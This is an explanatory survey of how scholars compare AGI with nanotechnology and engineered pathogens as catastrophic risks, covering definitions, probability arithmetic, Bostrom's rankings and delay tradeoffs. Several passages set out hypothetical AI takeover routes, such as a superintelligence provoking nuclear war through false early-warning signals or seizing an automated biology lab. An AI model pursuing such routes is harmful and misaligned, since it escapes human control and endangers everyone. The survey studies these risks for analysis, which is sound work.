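# Artificial General Intelligence Among Risky Emerging Technologies: How Scholars Compare Feasibility, Timelines and Danger

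## AGI, nanotechnology and biotechnology as subjects of risk research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Since about 2000, scholars of very large disasters have usually studied it alongside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of manufacturing with programmable molecular machines, and have treated nuclear weapons as the precedent. Biotechnology is already an industry, while molecular nanotechnology is still a proposal. How close AGI is depends partly on how the term is defined.

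### The technologies and the dangers attached to them

On most definitions, a system would count as an AGI if it could take over an accountant's desk work, then a patent lawyer's, and learn each job about as well as a capable person would. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10%, and tested AI systems on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. Because the abilities are weighted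 equally, a system with full marks in nine and zero in the tenth would score 90% and still not count as an AGI.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes defining AGI by human abilities. It quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, for whom an AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. It also objects that human cognition is not really general, which would count against Hendrycks's definition too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the Hendrycks test excludes autonomous agency, meaning the capacity to pursue goals on one's own initiative, and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. This objection matters more for the study of risk, because many arguments about dangerous AI concern that capacity.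 A machine could pass the test without autonomous agency, or have it and still fail the test on memory. A forecast of "AGI by 2040" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it is better than humans at only one game. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) illustrates the danger with an extreme case in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

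Molecular nanotechnology would use programmable, molecule-sized machines to guide molecules into chosen positions. A mature version might be a desktop factory that assembles a computer processor with every atom in its designed place. Nothing like that exists. Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is nanomaterials made by ordinary bulk chemistry, such as the very fine titanium dioxide particles in some sunscreens. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed molecular nanotechnology, calls the popular description of it as building things "atom by atom" a "technically inaccurate popularization", according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that investigated the subject. Drexler also told the organization that his proposal includes no "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

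Gray goo is the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines escape and consume the biosphere. Bostrom describes bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter. He reserves the name for accidents and treats deliberate release as a separate and larger worry. One can expect molecular nanotechnology and still dismiss gray goo, as Drexler nearly did. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he published a paper that year arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines.

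Risk research on biotechnology often concerns synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts or whole genomes. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterial genome from synthetic DNA and put it into a cell, which then grew and divided. An engineered pandemic is one that begins with a deliberately modified or synthesized pathogen, whether it is released in an attack or by accident. No case has been confirmed. Bostrom uses the example of Australian researchers who altered mousepox, a virus that never threatened people, while trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice. The altered virus killed every infected mouse, and half of the vaccinated ones. Their pest-control research thus also showed how a virus can become deadlier. Knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual use.

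### Feasibility, timeline and risk

People often confuse three questions about such technologies. Feasibility is whether the technology can exist, given physics and what engineers could conceivably build. A timeline is a forecast of when it will exist. Risk concerns the harm that might follow. Baum (2009), in a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, repeats the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude.

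An answer about a technology's feasibility, timing or danger does not settle the other two. In 2004 Drexler still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but he argued that manufacturers had no need to build them. Someone else might be certain that AGI will arrive, expect it only in two centuries, and rate it the gravest danger of all. Calling a technology "speculative" is therefore unhelpful, because the word may express doubt about any of the three.

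### Magnitude: existential risk and global catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 paper defined an existential risk as one that would, if it came about, either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Much of the later literature uses this definition. He arrives at it by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An existential risk is global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as global but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

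Global catastrophe is a wider category than existential catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) uses the term loosely for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. It would include an influenza pandemic that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses, but not an earthquake that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars in damage. The threshold between those figures is deliberately vague. By this standard, the Spanish flu and both world wars were global catastrophes, though not existential ones.

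Researchers who ask experts for numerical estimates need a more precise definition. One common threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people, about eighty times the deaths in the influenza example. Another is a world with fewer than 5,000 people left, a practical stand-in for extinction that allows for a few survivors. Bostrom's criterion of "potential" doesn't specify a number of people. The hypothetical outcomes below show how much the answers can differ between definitions.

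| Imagined outcome | 10% of humanity dead | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills one billion people and societies recover within a century | Yes | No | No |
| A disaster leaves 4,000 survivors, whose descendants rebuild over millennia | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world dictatorship takes hold without mass death and never ends | No | No | Yes |
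| Everybody dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of threshold can change which technology looks more dangerous. A pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity but be very unlikely to reach the last few thousand people, whereas some outcomes people fear from AI, such as a permanent loss of control over the future, might involve few deaths. Bostrom's wording is also harder to apply to AI than to a virus. If machines killed every human and carried on by themselves, Earth-originating intelligent life would arguably still exist, and it would be debatable whether its potential had survived.

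Bostrom and Cirkovic say that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a merely global one depends very sensitively on how much weight one gives to the lives of people who might exist in the future. Someone who gives those lives little weight will see a difference of degree between losing 90% of humanity and losing all of it, while someone who gives them a lot of weight may think that losing the last 10% matters more than losing the first 90%.

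### Probability without a track record

The probabilities in this literature are subjective because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Each expresses how strongly a person believes something on the evidence available at the time. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic test, in 1945, when some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide based on what they knew then. Betting markets can put a price on some beliefs, but they are little help with human extinction because, as Bostrom points out, nobody would be left to pay a winning bet.

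Many of the published figures are also conditional, meaning that they give the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The notation P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B. For a technology that does not exist yet, feasibility, timeline and danger fit together like this:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(feasible) × P(built by 2100 | feasible) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | built by 2100)

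Suppose one forecaster puts the three factors at 80%, 50% and 5%, and another puts them at 10%, 40% and 50%. Both arrive at a total risk of 2%, but they would respond differently to new evidence. If a laboratory demonstration showed that the technology is feasible, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 2.5% and the second's to 20%. Estimates of conditional and total risk are also not directly comparable, since the same person can believe that nanotechnology carries a 50% risk if someone builds it and a 2% risk this century.

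Time is another trap. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk over the whole period is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A river with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years and a 63% chance in a century. Adding up the yearly risks would wrongly give 30% and 100%. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. Those assumptions are reasonable for rivers but not for emerging technologies, whose risk is zero until the technology exists and may then rise as more people acquire it or fall as defenses improve. For these technologies, one has to multiply together a separate chance of survival for each year, and the answer depends heavily on the timeline.

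### How the grouping arose

In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler recalls that his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the word "nanotechnology" for the physicist Richard Feynman's vision of nanomachines that make atomically precise products. The book also warned of runaway replicators, a scenario he now calls "an obsolete distraction". The grouping of nanotechnology with other technologies reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* printed *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) put genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products can copy themselves. Bostrom's paper followed in 2002, and in 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Hour* (*Our Final Century* in Britain). The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin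 Rees* lists genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines and super-intelligent robots among the threats the book covers. In an essay written to accompany the book, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) focused on engineered airborne viruses and on how much harm a single person might do by malice or error. The book's best-known line, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?*, puts the odds that "our present civilization on Earth" will survive to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. Spread evenly over the 97 years that remained, that is a risk of about 0.7% a year. The estimate concerns the survival of civilization, so a person could accept it and still think human extinction very unlikely.

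In July 2008 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day meeting on global catastrophic risks and polled the participants on how likely various disasters were. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) lists pandemics and nanotechnology among the topics. A volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic came out the same month, with separate chapters on AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and nuclear war. By 2023 AI was being grouped with a different set of risks. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, as with "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and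 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta. The preamble said the aim was to open up discussion, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports, and the statement gives no probabilities or timeline. It also doesn't mention nanotechnology, although Bostrom's 2002 ranking of sudden ways for humanity to die out had put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. The omission is weak evidence that the signatories had considered nanotechnology and ruled it out, because the words "such as" introduce examples.

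## Arguments that group the technologies by shared dangers

Scholars group AGI with biotechnology and nanotechnology for quite different reasons, and some of those reasons apply to AI much better than others.

### Self-replication and cheap access

Joy thought the common danger was that robots, microbes and nanomachines can copy themselves, so one can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where messages that multiply out of control are a familiar fault, which he considered a nuisance that could at worst take a network down. He feared that uncontrolled copying by machines and organisms would do serious damage in the physical world.

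Joy also argued that the new technologies would be easier to acquire than the older weapons. Nuclear weapons had at first required practically unobtainable raw materials and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group or even one person could cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also expected them to be harder to control because companies were developing them for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the older weapons.

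Joy's own example of computer networks suggests that self-copying and easy access are not enough to make a technology catastrophic, and that the danger also depends on what the copies can do. Anyone with some skill can write a program that copies itself, but Joy did not think such a program could end civilization.

Robotics fit awkwardly in the group from the start. Joy thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species able to make evolved copies of itself would then be only a small step away. But the passage that first troubled him, by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, describes people leaving more and more decisions to machines because the machines make better ones, until society can no longer survive switching them off. The passage doesn't mention self-replicating robots, and the dependence it describes could develop with a fixed number of machines.

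Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He wanted this because the technologies would be easy to obtain, and he had little faith in defenses. Drexler had suggested an "active shield", a kind of immune system of nanomachines for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. His model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that inspectors would have a harder task with the new technologies because commercial and military work on them look alike. Bostrom was more doubtful in 2002. He argued that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal if the banned thing replicates in the wild. Easy access is also the main reason to doubt that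 relinquishment would work, and Bostrom thought it would be extremely difficult to prevent every breach of a ban on a lucrative technology that needs no rare materials.

### Bostrom's 2002 ranking

Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life from Earth might end suddenly, roughly by how probable he thought each was. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He thought a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defense against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability. Attackers would not need rare isotopes or a conspicuous factory. Even if defenses stopped terrorists, states might still enter an arms race. Bostrom cited an earlier argument that molecular manufacturing would be less stable than nuclear weapons because each side would have strong reasons to keep building more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

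Bostrom ranked nuclear war second. He was not sure it would kill everyone, but he thought the uncertainty was enough to make it an existential risk. Scientists did not understand the climatic effects of a large war well, later arms races might produce bigger arsenals, and the survivors of a collapse might die out. He ranked third the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that whoever runs it shuts it down. He had argued for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously, and thought it would be dishonest to leave the risk out unless someone refuted his argument.

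Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Its makers might give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity, for example by mistaking a means for a final aim, and its intellectual advantage might let it succeed. He ranked an engineered pathogen with long latency and high mortality fifth. He doubted that vaccines would always keep up, and he saw no way to contain the findings of open research, such as the mousepox result. He placed gray goo only sixth because careful engineers could design machines that cannot replicate, that depend on a chemical absent from nature, or that stop working if they mutate. He conceded that military pressure might override such care, as it had with nuclear technology.

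Bostrom warned that he meant the order as a basis for discussion, and he attached no probability to any of the six. His reasons for putting nanotechnology first all concern what would happen once it existed. In the three-factor formula given earlier, they support a high value for the last factor, P(catastrophe | built), but don't address the other two. A reader who doubts that anyone can build molecular machines could therefore accept all of his reasons and still rank nanotechnology last.

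The list also understates AI's role in Bostrom's paper. Superintelligence appears again among what he calls "shrieks", outcomes in which an advanced civilization develops but achieves only a narrow part of its potential. A flawed superintelligence might impose mistaken goals on the world, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and rule through it. Bostrom thought shrieks had substantial probability but did not rank them against sudden extinction, so AI's fourth place on the list does not reflect his view of its overall danger.

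### Tools and the agents who use them

Bostrom wrote a good deal about dangerous tools but very little about who would use them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argued that a tool destroys nothing until an agent uses it, through either "error or terror". Torres imagined one world with many doomsday technologies and a peaceful, compassionate population, and another with only one such technology and a species that loves war. The first world would be safer, even though it has more of these technologies.

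Torres then asks who would press a button that killed everyone, including themselves. Most states and most political terrorists would not, because they hope to survive and change the world. That leaves superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, radical environmentalists and apocalyptic religious groups. Torres also lists rogue states, mainly because one of them might impose a permanent tyranny. Torres found no notable group that had wanted everyone to die, including its own members, but thought one could appear.

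Far more people could cause a disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose. Torres gives a projected world population of 9.3 billion for 2050. If 1% of those people had hobby laboratories, there would be 93 million of these laboratories, with little oversight. Torres also notes in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016) that many more agents might start a global catastrophe than would want to end the species. Malice may therefore account for a larger share of the risk of losing 10% of humanity than of the risk of losing everyone.

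### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers a framework that covers both tools and agents. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

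Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could also confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty of both would remain. He concludes that humanity was lucky that bombs are hard to make.

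Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. Human motives are also so varied that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction were very unlikely. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

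Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what goes wrong. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes too easy, and the threshold depends on how much damage a single success does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilization to last only a few years. This is a more exact version of Joy's point about self-replication.

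Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many of them a new technology would need in order to devastate civilization, and he suggests that the answer is roughly as likely to lie between one and ten as between ten and a hundred, and so on upward. If there are N such people, halving their number then removes only this fraction of the risk:

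log 2 / log N

With a million people the reduction is 5%, and with a thousand it is 10%, which is the range that Bostrom suggests.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the dangerous actors are powerful and have ordinary motives. States might gain so much from striking first that even peaceful ones would consider it. Bostrom names biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and AI as possible causes. A race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of pressure, if the leading developer had to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Type-2b covers damage that builds up from many small acts, as with greenhouse gases. Type-0 covers bad luck, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet even though everyone had good reason to think it was safe.

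Biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI can thus all fall under Type-2a. An AGI with its own goals is harder to place, because the apocalyptic residual consists of human beings. An unintended takeover would belong to Type-0 if careful developers had misjudged their system, and to Type-2a if competition had rushed developers.

Bostrom thinks that only very effective preventive policing, together with strong global governance, could protect against the whole range of black balls. As an extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which he estimates would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world economic output. He acknowledges that these powers could entrench a tyranny, and he does not say whether they would be worth having overall. By contrast, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) proposes ways to reduce the risks from nanotechnology and AGI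 without centralized control, with trustworthy cybersecurity as a precondition. Another difficulty with Bostrom's scheme is that AI software would watch the camera feeds, which might be acceptable for stopping a home-made pandemic but would be a questionable precaution against AGI.

### Dangerous technologies that people have reason to want

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) groups together technologies that would greatly improve human life if they succeeded but could end civilization if they failed. The dilemma is whether to use such a technology and accept that risk, or go without its benefits. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy and comfortable person would refuse, but someone who is poor and seriously ill might have reasons to play.

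His two main examples are AGI and stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere that block some sunlight. The particles drop out after about five to ten years. If a war or pandemic prevented people from replacing them, temperatures would rise rapidly toward what they would have been without geoengineering, and the survivors of the first disaster would face a second one.

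For AGI, Baum imagines a 50% chance that it kills everyone and a 50% chance that it lets the population double with no loss in quality of life. If N is the population without AGI, the expected population with it is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2N = N

so someone who cared only about the expected number of people would be indifferent. At 51% for success the figure is 1.02N, and that person would have to launch. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the rule, and Baum himself leaves it as a question.

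He then supposes that humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes if nobody builds AGI. Launching now looks better even on survival alone, because it gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving instead of 40%. But this comparison assumes that a successful AGI would remove the other dangers. It also ignores the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer or governments reduce the other threats. Baum wrote that nobody had to make the decision yet, and he suggested that better living conditions would make the gamble less tempting.

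This grouping leaves out some of what Joy and Bostrom include. A pathogen engineered as a weapon has no benefit for humanity to weigh against its risk, so the dilemma applies only to the wider research that makes such a pathogen possible. Baum also names technologies that promise large benefits with little added risk of catastrophe, such as nuclear fusion power and more sustainable design.

### Why AI might be a different kind of technology

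Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) as the chapter on AI for Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume. He warned that people very easily come to believe they understand AI when they do not. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) called AI the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from statistics, and physicists can use well-confirmed theory to rule out most disasters at particle accelerators, but neither method works for AI. Yudkowsky thought this made AI more worrisome, though a lack of data alone justifies only wider uncertainty, in both directions.

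Yudkowsky's case is stronger where he describes how a disaster could happen. He argues that people predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, and that this fails for machines because two AI designs might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. In an experiment he cites, participants who heard stories about a computer with sensors covering the whole earth still thought of it in strongly human terms. He imagines a disaster without malice or a laboratory escape, in which researchers keep adding algorithms that work, without understanding how the whole system operates, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly.

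In one example, he said the early hope that layered neural networks would turn out to be intelligent was like alchemy. Today's leading AI systems are layered neural networks, so he was too dismissive of what the method could achieve. But their developers still cannot fully explain how they work, which was the safety concern in his argument.

Yudkowsky also objected to plotting AI on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy. He argued that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun forget that intelligence produced the gun, and that a tall building never starts doing its own engineering. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea of self-improving machines to I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then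 find further improvements, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Unlike a virus, which makes more viruses of roughly the same ability, each machine in Good's argument is better than the last. How far this would go depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If each improvement allows another half as large, the total gain never exceeds twice the first.

### The technologies compared by their properties

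The table compares nuclear weapons with the three newer technologies. Its column on nanotechnology assumes that someone has already built a general-purpose molecular factory.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Molecular nanotechnology | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | None | Yes, inside hosts | Possible, but factories may not need it | Copies itself as software and might design better successors |
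| Materials and cost of access | Plutonium or enriched uranium, at great expense | Biological skill and fairly ordinary laboratory supplies | No rare materials | Very large amounts of computing to develop, much less to copy |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy: plants are large and tests leave radioactivity | Hard: the work resembles medical research | Hard: no large plant needed | Data centers are visible, but what runs inside them is not |
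| Attack and defense | Attack has the advantage, though fear of retaliation deters it | Vaccines and monitoring help but may lag behind | Attack probably has the advantage at first | Unknown, and AI could help either side |
| Who does the harm | States, by choice or accident | States, groups, individuals or careless laboratories | States, groups, individuals or careless builders | People who misuse it, developers who misjudge it, or the system itself |
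| Power to remove other risks | Small: might deflect an asteroid | The same science yields vaccines and cures | Might defeat many diseases | Potentially very large |

Engineered pathogens and nanomachines are similar in almost every row. AGI differs most from both in who causes the harm and how many other risks it might remove.

Access to AI has also changed. In 2014 Baum wrote that AGI needs no exotic materials and that someone might develop it on any sufficiently powerful computer. The leading developers now train their systems in data centers with many thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Training AI now looks more like enriching uranium than like Joy's picture of knowledge that anyone can use. A finished model, however, is a file that a thief can copy.

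### Denying access, and where that fails

Many safeguards keep dangerous things away from people who would misuse them. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should sell synthetic DNA, rather than letting customers buy machines to make their own. He also favors background checks for staff in some laboratories. These measures can fail, but they address the right problem, because someone who wants to cause a pandemic poses little threat without a pathogen.

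Torres argues that an AI with at least human-level intelligence would be an agent in its own right, and that scholars had wrongly classified it as a tool. Such an AI might choose its own means of causing harm. A superintelligence could provoke a nuclear war by sending false signals to early-warning systems, or take over an automated biology laboratory and make a pathogen there. If molecular factories did not exist yet, it might build them. Better laboratory security would block only one of these routes. A pathogen also needs no further human help once released, and it may evolve resistance to a vaccine, but it cannot anticipate the vaccine and plan around it.

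Keeping AGI away from malicious people would also do little to prevent disasters caused by honest developers who misjudge their own systems. Restricting who can build AGI could still help by reducing the number of attempts. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance of at least one disaster would be 2% with one developer and 33% with twenty. But the one remaining developer would still pose a 2% risk, which could be lowered only by making the system safer.

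One reply to these arguments is that AI is also a tool that people can misuse. Torres accepts this for narrow AI, which is capable only in particular domains. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI's power, so an argument that holds for a weak system may not hold for a strong one. An AGI also doesn't have to be an agent, since a system could pass the Hendrycks test without autonomous agency. If it simply did what its users asked, the main question would again be who could use it, as with a pathogen, although an AGI could help with many kinds of weapon.

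Tight restrictions would keep a superintelligence from terrorists, but they would also leave it with a small group. Even if it were perfectly obedient, that group could use it to impose its values on the world, as Bostrom warned in 2002 about the first superintelligence. Pathogens do not pose this problem. Only two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus, and this has not given either of them power over everyone else.

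## Arguments about which technology should arrive first

Bostrom doubted in 2002 that bans on lucrative technologies would hold, but he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and possibly in what order. He thought policy should concentrate on this, and he proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development.

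For biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying anything that would help someone make a biological weapon. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defenses in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons, because it is very hard to contain a secret that many people share. He considered research that helps attack and defense equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country does it. Rival countries are unlikely to agree on which of them is responsible.

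*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) restated the idea for people who work on innovation policy. Its precedent is low-emission energy, which governments have promoted because it replaces fossil fuels. Wind power is a substitute, since it does the same job as coal with less risk. Other helpful technologies make the risky technology itself safer, or defend people against it as a vaccine does. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the idea but kept its conditions, which are that planners can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are "sometimes viable". Climate change is a fairly easy case for foresight, since scientists could measure what carbon dioxide was doing. With AGI or molecular nanotechnology, planners would have to judge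 the effects of something nobody has built.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, and it accumulates as long as the condition lasts. Asteroid impacts are an example, and so is nuclear war while large arsenals exist. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the launch of the first superintelligence, and humanity faces it once.

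Delaying a dangerous step does not in itself make the step more dangerous, and may make it safer if people use the time to prepare. But the state risks keep adding up during the delay.

Some technologies involve both kinds of risk. Inventing nuclear weapons was a step risk, and their continued existence has been a state risk ever since. Synthetic biology may follow the same pattern if the ability to make a dangerous pathogen persists and spreads to more people.

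### AGI first, and the cost of haste

Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up the design of defenses, which would shorten the period of vulnerability to destructive nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one main exception, for anyone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence through uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), which nanotechnology would make much easier. He also assumed that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point.

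However, launching advanced AI earlier can make it more dangerous, because safety researchers would have less time to make it "aligned", meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. By 2014 Bostrom was less keen on speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to his book, he found fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of waiting to be low relative to the step risk from AI.

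*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates the risks on both sides. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point, bringing it close to zero after 50 years. He calls these figures very uncertain but argues that rough figures are enough because the risks he compares differ by factors of hundreds.

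McAleese took his estimates of the state risks from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, and the natural risks lower. Together they come to about 0.003% a year, roughly one three-hundredth of the reduction in AI risk that McAleese expects from a year of safety research. If these were the only other dangers, he concludes, humanity could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk. But his own assumptions give no reason to wait longer than about 50 years, because by then almost no AI risk would be left to remove.

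Other dangerous technologies make waiting more costly. For this century, McAleese takes from Ord a risk of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human making and 1 in 50 for a remaining group of such dangers. If the three are independent, the combined risk is

1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 8.4%

McAleese compares this 8.4% with Ord's 10% for AI and judges that AI may carry about as much risk as all the other technological steps combined. The comparison is loose because well over half of the 8.4% comes from the two miscellaneous categories, which include dangers nobody has identified yet.

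If an aligned superintelligence would remove all the other dangers, these figures imply a 90% chance of survival if it came first, because humanity would face only the 10% risk from AI. If it came last, the chance would be 0.916 × 0.9, or about 82%. Hurrying would cancel this advantage if it raised the risk from AI to 17.6%. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, losing about eight years of safety research would have that effect. McAleese considers this "reordering" strategy unreliable for the same reason. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well, so that AGI can come first without arriving sooner.

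The near equality of the two totals is also little help in deciding whether to wait one more year, which depends on how much a year's delay lowers the risk from AI and how much other risk people run in the meantime. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the 8.4% comes to about 0.11% a year. On McAleese's figures, waiting would therefore still be worthwhile until safety research slowed to around a tenth of the pace he assumed.

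Waiting also carries a risk that this comparison leaves out. If computers keep getting cheaper during a delay, more organizations will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could create one on a personal computer.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula combines these considerations. Let h be the yearly risk from all sources other than AGI, T the number of years until AGI arrives, and a the risk from AGI itself. If an aligned AGI ends every other risk, humanity's chance of survival is

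Survival = (1 − h)ᵀ × (1 − a)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AGI would arrive in 10 years and carry a 10% risk, and that people could delay it by another 20 years. Call the risk from AGI after the delay a′. The delay pays only if

(1 − h)³⁰ × (1 − a′) > (1 − h)¹⁰ × 0.9

People live through the first 10 years in either case, so dividing both sides by (1 − h)³⁰ leaves

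1 − a′ > 0.9 / (1 − h)²⁰

If h is 0.1%, the chance of getting through the extra 20 years is 0.999²⁰, or 0.980. Dividing 0.9 by 0.980 gives 0.918, so the delay has to bring the risk from AGI below about 8.2%. If h is 0.3%, the chance of getting through those years is 0.942. Dividing 0.9 by 0.942 gives 0.956, so the risk has to fall below about 4.4%.

| Yearly risk from other sources | Chance of surviving the extra 20 years | The delay pays if AGI risk falls from 10% to below |
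|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (McAleese's total for state risks) | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.3% | 94.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.6% | 88.7% | No level is low enough |

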